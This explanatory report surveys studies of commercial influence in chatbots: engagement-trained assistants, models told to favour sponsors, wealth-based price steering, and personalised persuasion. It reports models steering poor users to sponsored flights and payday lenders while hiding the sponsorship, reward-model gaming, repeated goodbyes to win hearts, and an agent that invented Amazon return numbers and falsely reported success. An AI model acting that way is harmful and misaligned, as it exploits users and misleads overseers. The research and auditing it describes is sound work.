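Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, partly on the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

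| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training reinforced goodbyes because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Both new versions also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training a chatbot on it rewarded warmth but did little to reward accuracy.

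These results show nothing like the manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced. The moderate version lost little helpfulness, and Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes because they were looking for such side effects. But they broke the results down by type of conversation, not by type of user. If the new versions had treated one vulnerable user in fifty differently, the difference probably wouldn't have shown up in these averages.

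The second account concerns the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that the goal was to increase engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they did once they started (depth). Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on random groups of users for a week each, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta trained the characters mainly on paid annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging, and used predictions of whether real users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples.

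Version 12 was the exception. On users' conversations, the reward model rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat any such win rate above 65% as a warning. This helps Meta avoid software that scores well without engaging people, but because engagement was the goal, it does not protect users from software that engages them against their interests. The characters also became better at following instructions, and Meta checked each version for safety, but neither measure shows whether users benefited from talking to them longer.

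### What carries over to assistants

Meta's two accounts show that the loop works on deployed chatbots, at least for approval and engagement. Neither used ad clicks or purchases as the reward. The evidence on those comes from shops, feeds and targeted ads, and assistants differ from these in ways that could make steering stronger or weaker.

A shopping site ranks products, while an assistant also writes the description and the argument for buying. It often names one product where a site would list thirty. On Expedia, comparing hotels gave people some protection from the ranking. Someone who accepts an assistant's single suggestion skips that comparison and may lose the protection. This is an inference from how people book hotels, and no experiment described so far has tested it on assistants.

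The problem of the refilled bowl probably applies less to someone with a practical question than to people who use a chatbot for company. The woman asking about rent wants an answer, and no endless stream of posts follows it. Assistants also have far fewer reactions to learn from than feeds, which track every pause and scroll. An assistant might get a heart on one message in a thousand, though a company with hundreds of millions of users still collects plenty.

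Memory makes it easier for an assistant to target vulnerable users. The chatbot in the 2024 experiment could single them out because each conversation came with some background about the person. Real users rarely provide that background themselves, but an assistant's memory can supply it, as with the saved entry about a user who relied heavily on ChatGPT's health advice. A model trained on approval or sales could learn to target such users without anyone labeling them vulnerable, as long as people with similar entries respond differently from everyone else.

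What a system learns also depends on how soon its results are measured. Meta's engagement model predicts whether a user will write again within ten minutes, and its live tests lasted a week. The cost of a bad loan takes months to appear, so a system trained on such short-term results would count the click on the loan offer but not the user's later regret. Rewarding results over a longer period would capture some of that regret, but it would also reward the software for changing what users want, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

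OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and says it keeps the ad system separate from the chat model. If clicks and purchases never enter the model's training data, the most direct form of the loop cannot operate. But the loop can also operate through a company's choice of which model to release. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to block new versions that users would like less, and Nie and colleagues test every update on live users before choosing. If a company compared five versions of its assistant this way and kept the one that brought in the most revenue, a version could win because it happened to make borrowing sound slightly more normal. This could happen without any advertiser changing an answer or any click entering the training data. Separating the ad system from the chat model would not prevent this, though there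 is no evidence that OpenAI chooses its models this way.

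## What chatbots do when told to favour a sponsor

A company that wants its assistant to favour a sponsor can put that instruction in the system prompt instead of retraining the model. AI companies sell access to their models and let buyers write this prompt, so researchers can give a model the same instruction and count how often the model follows it.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first systematic tests of this kind. The paper drew on US advertising rules and the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language who held that people in conversation expect one another to say enough but not too much, to have grounds for what they say, to keep to the point and to be clear. From these it described seven situations in which a company gains if its chatbot treats the user worse. The chatbot might recommend a more expensive sponsored product, interrupt a purchase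 to mention one, praise one without grounds, hide its price, or hide the fact that it is sponsored. It might also send the user to a paid service she does not need, or to one that is likely to harm her.

### A flight to Mumbai

In the main test, the system prompt set the model up as the assistant for a flight-booking site with three sponsoring airlines and gently encouraged it to favour them. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could offer two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. In some trials the user's job and circumstances suggested that she was well off, and in others that she was poor. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning style (answering directly or working through the problem first).

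Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The researchers also tried two rewordings of the instruction, and neither made a significant difference.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off users and 48.6% of poor ones. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended it to more than half of poor users, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to them. Reasoning raised the rate for well-off users by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for poor users by 9, though the drop was within the margin of error. Larger models treated users better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families and, to a smaller extent, among OpenAI's GPT models, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

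The well-off user pays about twice as much for a flight on a similar schedule, even if treating rich and poor users differently may look considerate because $750 matters more to someone with little money. Models may also suggest expensive options to richer people when nobody is paying for the recommendation, so the gap between rich and poor users does not by itself measure the sponsor's influence.

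### Does the size of the payment matter?

Wu and colleagues then told the models how much money the user had and what share of the ticket price the site would earn as commission. They fitted the results to this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c_N − c_S)/w + γ × r × c_S

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight to the chance that it does not. c_N and c_S are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, while β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the cost for the user and the income for the company.

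If the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600, the extra $750 is 150% of the wealth of someone with $500, but less than 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. The site earns $13.50 from the sponsored flight at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%.

Most models leaned towards the sponsored flight from the start and became less likely to recommend it as the burden on the user grew. They responded less consistently to the commission. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of only 0.01, and GPT-5.1 had 0.81 and 0.35. Some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

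*Just Ask for a Table*, a replication published in May, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. When the user had $500, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 15% of trials at a 1% commission and in 10% at a 20% commission. When she had $200,000, the figures were 93% and 90%.

A profit-seeking company in the r + θu model would bias its advice more as the payment grew. These chatbots mostly reacted to being told that a sponsor existed, so a sponsor paying 1% could get much the same treatment as one paying 20%. A company that wanted its chatbot's advice to depend on the size of the payment could name only its best-paying sponsors in the system prompt.

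Although the models responded to users' wealth, they did not reliably protect people who were short of money. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one in 21.4% of trials on average. Wu and colleagues think the rate fell because the models inferred that an unaffordable flight was unlikely to sell, which would be a commercial reason rather than concern for the user. When the user could afford neither flight, the average rose to 31.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to 93% of poor users who could afford neither.

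### Interruptions, omissions and loans

In a second test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway. GPT-4o graded the replies. The table gives results for poor users when the model reasoned first. The last three columns are percentages of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Hid its price | Hid the sponsorship |
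|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 18% | 0% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 3% | 0% | 74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56% | 16% | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 55% | 55% | 29% | 61% |

The paper's text gives a lower figure, 28%, for how often Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned the sponsored flight to these users.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops. When the models misled users, they did so through emphasis and omission. The researchers shuffled which airlines were sponsors, so an impartial adviser should have described the sponsored flight as better at most half the time. Across all the models, replies hid the price in 21% of cases, mostly because of a few older or weaker models, but hid the sponsorship in 65%. Claude 4.5 Opus did comparatively well on the main test,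 and in these replies it never described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it never mentioned the sponsorship either.

A third set of tests covered services instead of flights. In one, a user asked for help with a maths problem while the system prompt encouraged the model to promote study services. Every model tried to solve the problem rather than withholding help to send the user to a sponsor. But Claude 4.5 Opus also advertised a study service in 25% of its replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

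The other test resembles the woman's question about rent. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short, expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next did so every time when they answered directly. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them 0% to 1% of the time.

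### Whose side the chatbot is on

If a chatbot favours sponsors because its instructions encourage it to, the obvious remedy is to add an instruction to put the customer first. Wu and colleagues tried this in the flight test by telling the models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or equally for both.

Many models' recommendations shifted in the expected direction but still fell well short of putting the customer first. For one of the two types of user, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight at least 51% of the time under every instruction. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, the added instruction raised the rate in all but one case, often to above 90%, even when it told them to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, answering directly, recommended the sponsored flight much less often whichever side it was told to favour. A company that adds such an instruction in good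 faith therefore has to test whether it works on the model it uses.

The chatbot's assigned role may also matter. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) reports that Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, varied the party that a shopping agent acted for and concluded that the assigned role biases it towards sponsors. In the flight test, the model worked for the booking site from the start, so part of its bias may have come from that role rather than from the encouragement to favour sponsors.

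### Repeating the tests

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers made three errors when they rebuilt the tests from the original paper's description, and each error moved a result by tens of percentage points.

The first error was a limit of 64 tokens per label for the judge, the model that labels each reply. A judge that reasons first used all 64 before reaching a verdict, so the software recorded every reply as unclear, and the sponsored flight's rate came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%. The second error was that some models returned their answers in a data field the software wasn't reading, so it stored blank replies and never judged them.

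In the third case, the judge could see the chatbot's private reasoning as well as its answer. The reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as disclosure to the user. This error alone would make chatbots seem very open about their sponsors. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, whereas the original paper had suggested about 96%.

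With the errors fixed, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to well-off users, though the gap was statistically significant for only three.

The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Three judges read the same replies from the open-weight models and found that the models recommended the sponsored flight in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. The judges disagreed even more about hidden sponsorship, which one found in 5% of replies and the other two in about a third. The original 65% figure for hidden sponsorship is therefore much less certain than the finding that most models often recommend the sponsored flight.

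One reported match with the original study also looks doubtful. *Just Ask for a Table* gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a leaning (α) of 0.81 and compares it with 0.86 in the original. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The 0.86 is probably already a probability, because Wu and colleagues call their figures base recommendation rates and all of them lie between 0 and 1. If so, the replication found 69% where the original found 86%. The much stronger response to wealth than to commission does not depend on this comparison.

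### Asking for a table

The replication also tested what users can do for themselves by adding one of four short requests to the user's message in the flight test. The system prompt stayed the same.

| The user asks the chatbot to | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| (no added request) | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
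| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as an independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The choice of judge hardly affected these results. But the request for a table also told the chatbot to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and asking for that without a table worked nearly as well in the open-weight models. Most of the effect may therefore have come from the instruction about price. Picking the cheapest acceptable option is a good rule when two flights have similar schedules, but it is much less useful for choosing a doctor or a laptop, where that option is often not the best.

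The last request tried to change the chatbot's role. It reduced sponsored recommendations on average, but had little effect on a few models. Google's small open model gemma-4-E4B, for example, recommended the sponsored flight in 46% of trials with the request and 45% without it.

*Just Ask for a Table* also compares the user's request with an instruction from the company. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only for the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table cut it to zero. The comparison is uneven because the user gave a precise rule for choosing, while the company only asked the model to take the customer's side.

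In the loan test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions by searching the replies for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and put such errors below 2%, but even finding no errors in 30 replies would not rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. The promotion rates would still be very high with that many errors.

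The researchers did not try the four requests in the loan test. They argue that comparison tools cannot help people in financial distress, who are in no position to shop around. This may be too pessimistic. If the woman asked for a table of every way to cover her rent, including ways that don't involve borrowing, the chatbot might list a payment plan with her landlord beside the loan. Nobody has tested this, and she would have to know to ask for such a table.

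### Newer models

The newest models in the original study date from late 2025. In September 2026, Li tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in an invented shop where the assistant could influence a simulated buyer only through the question it asked. The buyer answered honestly. GPT-6 Sol then made the recommendation in a separate session, where it saw the question and answer but not which product was sponsored.

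In one version, Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would gain from the sale of one product but that the model should remain helpful. The model covered both products' strong points in 39 of 40 cases, and none of the recommendations changed. In another version, Li told the model outright to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's. The sponsored product's share of recommendations then rose from 40% to 70%.

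One of Li's examples shows how a question can do this. Headphones A and B have equal battery life. B are more comfortable, but A are much better in a third respect, which the buyer cares about most. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more to her. She truthfully answers comfort, and a fixed statistical rule, which Li used as an alternative recommender, chooses B. Another model judged 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and found every recommendation consistent with what the buyer had said. An auditor therefore has to examine the assistant's questions as well as its recommendations.

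GPT-6 Sol resisted the milder instruction, which is encouraging, but this does not show how it would do in the flight test, where the model that recommends a flight also knows who the sponsors are. Li's 40 cases all follow one simple template and involve no real shoppers.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents that handled email, shopping and similar tasks. It put each agent under one of six kinds of pressure, including sponsorship, and checked whether the agent later misled the user about what it had done. Among runs with a clear verdict, the share judged deceptive was 0% for Claude Opus 5, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 16.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24.8% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates cover all six kinds of pressure, not just sponsorship, and an agent that openly bought the sponsor's product would not count as deceptive. One agent, GLM 5.3 FlashX,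 refused a sponsor's instruction while handling an Amazon return, then invented the return numbers and reported success.

### What obedience to a sponsor proves

The travel blog View from the Wing points out in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that none of these experiments shows that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steers its users, because the researchers told the models to favour sponsors. The blog thinks it is good for safety that models follow instructions. It adds that a richer traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline, and that no user asked about sponsorship.

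The blog is right about deployed products. No major company is known to give its general assistant such an instruction, and Lurie and colleagues audited ChatGPT's ads and found them clearly separate from the answers. The point about price also has some merit, because a model could take a high fare as a sign of quality. But Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so the overall result cannot be explained by the sponsors being better airlines.

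Following instructions does not fully explain the models' behaviour, though. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight even when told to serve only the customer. The instruction to promote payday lenders applied only when a loan was necessary for the user's benefit, but most models promoted them anyway. Claude 4.5 Opus was given the same instruction and declined, so a model can obey its system prompt without recommending a harmful loan.

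The experiments measure how much protection the model itself gives users when its system prompt works against their interests. Most of the models tested gave little. This matters most outside the big companies' own assistants. A travel site can build a chatbot on another company's model and write its own system prompt, as in the flight test, and OpenAI's promises about answers in ChatGPT do not cover that chatbot. Wu and colleagues therefore want websites to be held accountable for their chatbots, along with the companies that make the models.

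Paid content already reaches some models through outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. In November 2026, 579 of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers showed evidence of advertising, or about one in 175. Tool operators had inserted more than half of the ads themselves, so the money does not necessarily go to the assistant's maker. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. The models in the flight test were told which airlines were paying, but an agent that receives an unlabelled ad may be unable to tell its user that it was paid for.

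## What chatbots do when they know the user's circumstances

In the flight test, Wu and colleagues told each model which airlines were paying and gave it only a brief description of the user. An assistant with long-term memory or access to email has far more information about the person it advises, and this information could change its recommendations even when no seller pays.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in about 325,000 trials on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. The researchers work at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University.

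### How the study measured the price gap

In each trial, a fictional user asked an agent for help choosing a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan in Colorado or a PhD programme in computer science. The agent searched a catalogue of 200 options and recommended five. Flights cost between $91 and $883. The catalogue and its prices never changed, so the agent could affect what a user paid only through the options it recommended.

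There were 32 users, all called Alex. Each was either wealthy or struggling financially, and the researchers varied job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood in the same two-way fashion. Using every combination gives 2^5 = 32 people. Sixteen of them are wealthy and 16 are poor, and the two groups match exactly on the other four attributes. The main measure is

price gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users.

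A gap of $100 on flights means that the wealthy users' recommendations cost $100 more on average, although both groups made the same requests.

In some trials, the system prompt contained the user's whole profile. This resembles assistant memory, since *PersistBench* (2026) reports that many deployed systems put everything they remember into the model's input. In other trials, the agent could look up each attribute with a tool or open the user's emails. The inbox held ten emails, two for each attribute, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. An email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for a wealthy user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one. In control trials, the agent had no information about the user.

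No sponsor was involved, the system prompt was neutral, and nobody told the agents to consider wealth. The gap therefore measures how sensitive a model is to personal data and does not prove commercial bias.

### Dearer options for wealthier users

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every kind of purchase for which they had usable results. Because some Gemini models invented options, the study excluded a model's results for a kind of purchase if the model chose from the catalogue in fewer than half of its trials. Two Gemini models had usable results only for flights.

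Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall, at $198 for flights, $284 a month for insurance and about $3,500 a year for PhD programmes. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92, $122 and $763. The models, even those from different companies, also tended to recommend the expensive options to the same users. A wealthy user who asked a second assistant to check the first might therefore get much the same advice.

Compared with the control trials, personal information raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones. For insurance, it raised the average monthly price by $172 for wealthy users and lowered it by $14 for poor ones, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly steered wealthy people towards higher prices. Part of this imbalance may have a simpler explanation, since an agent has little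 room to go lower for poor users if it already recommends fairly cheap flights to strangers.

The size of the gap depended on how the agent got its information. The table shows the gap for flights, in dollars.

| Model | Profile in the prompt | Profile through a tool | Tool, with finances blocked | Two emails | All ten emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 136 | 198 | 4 | 248 | 59 |
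| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 249 | 177 | 17 | 175 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 134 | 92 | −1 | 149 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 153 | 107 | −11 | 68 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 148 | 141 | 10 | 80 | 87 |
| GPT-5-nano | 64 | 13 | −2 | 13 | 5 |

Several models had a wider gap after reading two emails than after reading all ten. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two, it chose the two about money in 97% of trials. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the rest of the inbox dilutes the signal of wealth. Their design may exaggerate this effect because it includes every combination of attributes, so a wealthy Alex might also have a shift schedule for an hourly job and an email about avoiding eviction. Real inboxes contain fewer contradictions, so reading more of one might not narrow the gap.

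Blocking the financial information almost eliminated the gap, but the experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. The wealthy and poor groups have the same mix of jobs and neighbourhoods, so an agent that cannot see their finances has no way to tell the groups apart. Outside the experiment, executives tend to be richer than hourly workers, so an agent could still guess a user's wealth from their job. Privacy settings that hide only financial information may therefore be less effective in practice.

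Hiding information other than the user's finances often widened the gap. For example, hiding the user's job raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, probably because the model then relied more on the user's financial information.

Priyanshu and colleagues cite GPT-5-nano as evidence that a model can access financial data without acting on it. It looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, yet its flight gap was only $13. But when the profile was already in the prompt, the flight gap rose to $64 and the insurance gap was $128 a month, so the model may just have been bad at using what it looked up.

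### Do wealthier users want dearer flights?

Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the price gap alone does not show that anyone is worse off. The wealthy users' options were usually better as well as more expensive. Wealthy people often prefer a direct flight or a better cabin, and a good human travel agent would take that into account.

The trials in which users said what they wanted are a better test. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. A preference for comfort cannot justify that gap, because the users had asked for the lowest price. In one trial, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago, and the agent read three emails about the user's finances and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although a $91 ticket was available. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price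 against anything else.

The defence works better for the other two models with published results. When users asked for the cheapest flight, the gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus's overall gap of $198 is an average across four kinds of request: no stated preference, cheapest, most comfortable and under $200. If all these figures come from the same set-up, and the price limit brought Opus's gap close to zero, the gap must have averaged nearly $390 for the other two kinds. Opus apparently based its choices on what wealthy users might like mainly when their requests allowed it. Even a $20 gap is hard to defend, though, because the five cheapest flights are the same for everybody.

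A price limit reduced the gap more than the word "cheapest" did, bringing it close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest option that suits someone like this user, whereas "under $200" is less ambiguous.

OpenAI said that the version of ChatGPT in the study differs from its consumer shopping product, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Anthropic and Google did not respond. OpenAI's objection is fair, because the researchers ran the models in their own software with invented users and one request per trial. They did not test memory built up over many conversations, or any model from the GPT-6 generation.

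A company could profit from this behaviour without asking for it. At a commission of 5%, the $601 ticket would earn the company about $30 and the $91 ticket less than $5, so it would lose money by correcting the model. Naming sponsors in the system prompt could add to the effect, since most models in the flight test recommended the sponsored flight more often to well-off users.

### Does personal data make a model more persuasive?

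An assistant that knows its user could also tailor its arguments to her. Early research suggested this would work well. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), ChatGPT wrote messages to match readers' personalities or political and moral outlooks, and the messages influenced attitudes and intended behaviour, including in consumer marketing. People do not always act on the intentions the study measured.

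In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than an uninformed human opponent of moving participants towards its side. Without them, its odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the same facts.

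The experiment does not establish that personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper claimed that they did, but the researchers had made an error in calculating the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in odds at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, a range that includes no effect.

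A much larger study found that personal data made chatbots slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They tried three ways of using personal data. In one, they gave the model the participant's current opinion and the participant's own explanation of it. In the other two, they trained models on such explanations along with facts such as age and party. Personal data increased the shift in opinion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and never by more than one point. A plain instruction to be persuasive shifted opinions by about 8.3 points, and telling the model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence added another 2.3.

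These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the corrected interval for GPT-4 is wide enough to include a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. A later experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), found that personalization was a disadvantage. An assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario that none of the 407 participants knew anything about. Its neutral messages were more persuasive than those framed around the participant's interests and background.

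Tailoring may matter more when a conversation is about buying something, which none of these were, because a good sales pitch depends on what the buyer needs and can pay, while a good argument about public policy can work on most people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that shoppers were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model tailored its pitch to them. The tailoring may not have caused this difference, because the model chose when to tailor and may have done so with people who were already easier to persuade. Each shopper used the chatbot only once, and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. They think an advertiser that matched products to people could do better.

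Personal data may help a seller more in choosing what to offer and when than in choosing the wording, as when a lender times a loan offer to when the woman's rent is due. The experiments on political persuasion could not detect this advantage because the researchers had already chosen the topic and the timing.

### Memory over days and weeks

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most research on persuasion by language models has used one-off encounters. Two studies from 2026 followed people for longer.

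In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, a second group's received a profile from a survey, and a third group's received neither. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed.

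After the last session, participants had to come up with unusual uses for a household object and could accept the chatbot's suggestions. Those whose chatbot had memory were no more likely to accept impossible ideas, but they accepted about 0.5 more plausible ones on average than people whose chatbot had no information about them. The rate at which they revealed personal details also grew faster. Both differences come from exploratory analyses that weren't corrected for multiple tests, so they need to be replicated. If the faster growth in disclosure is confirmed, memory would gradually give a company more information for choosing ads.

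Memory did not make people more willing to take advice in general. After the first session, participants with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than the third group was. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. The study did not use the chatbot to sell anything or change anybody's mind.

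*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to hidden influence in everyday use. The researchers built an assistant and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. Participants who already used AI could bring over a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. After participants had used the new assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers told it to argue quietly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

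Eight weeks of this hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. People exposed to the hidden campaign also thought the assistant slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

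This is reassuring about slow, hidden changes to people's preferences, but less so about purchases. A political campaigner has to wait for a chance to raise the subject, whereas someone who asks which loan to take has already raised it. A smaller test in the same study is closer to the loan example. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and told it to give some of them a more positive picture. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The experiment doesn't show what memory contributed, because the researchers did not compare assistants with and without it.

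Researchers are designing sales agents that remember how to persuade a particular customer. *MERIT* (2026) describes one for selling insurance. The agent stores how persuadable a customer persona has been, whether appeals to logic, emotion or credibility worked best, and which discounts worked in earlier years. This is a research design, and no major assistant is known to keep such a record.

Nobody has yet tested real long-term memory and real payments from sellers together on real users over months, though this combination matters most for the conflict of interest. The experiment would need four groups, with memory on or off and with or without a paying seller, because memory can change recommendations even when nobody pays. Suppose payment raised the share of users who bought the seller's product from 20% to 25% without memory, and from 20% to 40% with it. Memory would then have added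 15 percentage points to the effect of the payment. The companies that run the big assistants have the users and data to measure this, but have published no such result.

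## Whether users notice paid influence and can resist it

Fear of losing users' trust restrains a company only if users can tell when a payment has influenced an answer. In experiments, most users could not tell.

### Ads woven into answers

In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that worked product ads into its sentences. They first circulated the study in 2024 as *GenAI Advertising*, so its models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now dated. The software identified the topic of each conversation, inferred the user's interests and personality from the chat, picked one of ten suitable products at random, and prompted the model to mention it in its reply.

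The 179 participants, all US adults, thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality. They used it for about half an hour on tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no ads, a second saw unlabelled ads, and a third saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

Depending on the ad group, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular. Of the 58 people whose ads carried a label, about half did not notice it, and no more than four clicked on it.

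GPT-4o with unlabelled ads got the highest ratings of all the versions for helpfulness and credibility. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references. The version with labelled ads scored lower, but still above GPT-4o without ads on both measures. Each group had only about 30 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the ads clearly did not put people off, even though they slightly lowered a related model's scores on tests of coding and general knowledge.

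Opinions changed when the researchers asked directly about advertising. Many participants then called ads in answers manipulative or intrusive, and some felt tricked. One of them cited a cover letter for a teaching job in which the chatbot, writing as the applicant, had praised the design tool Canva.

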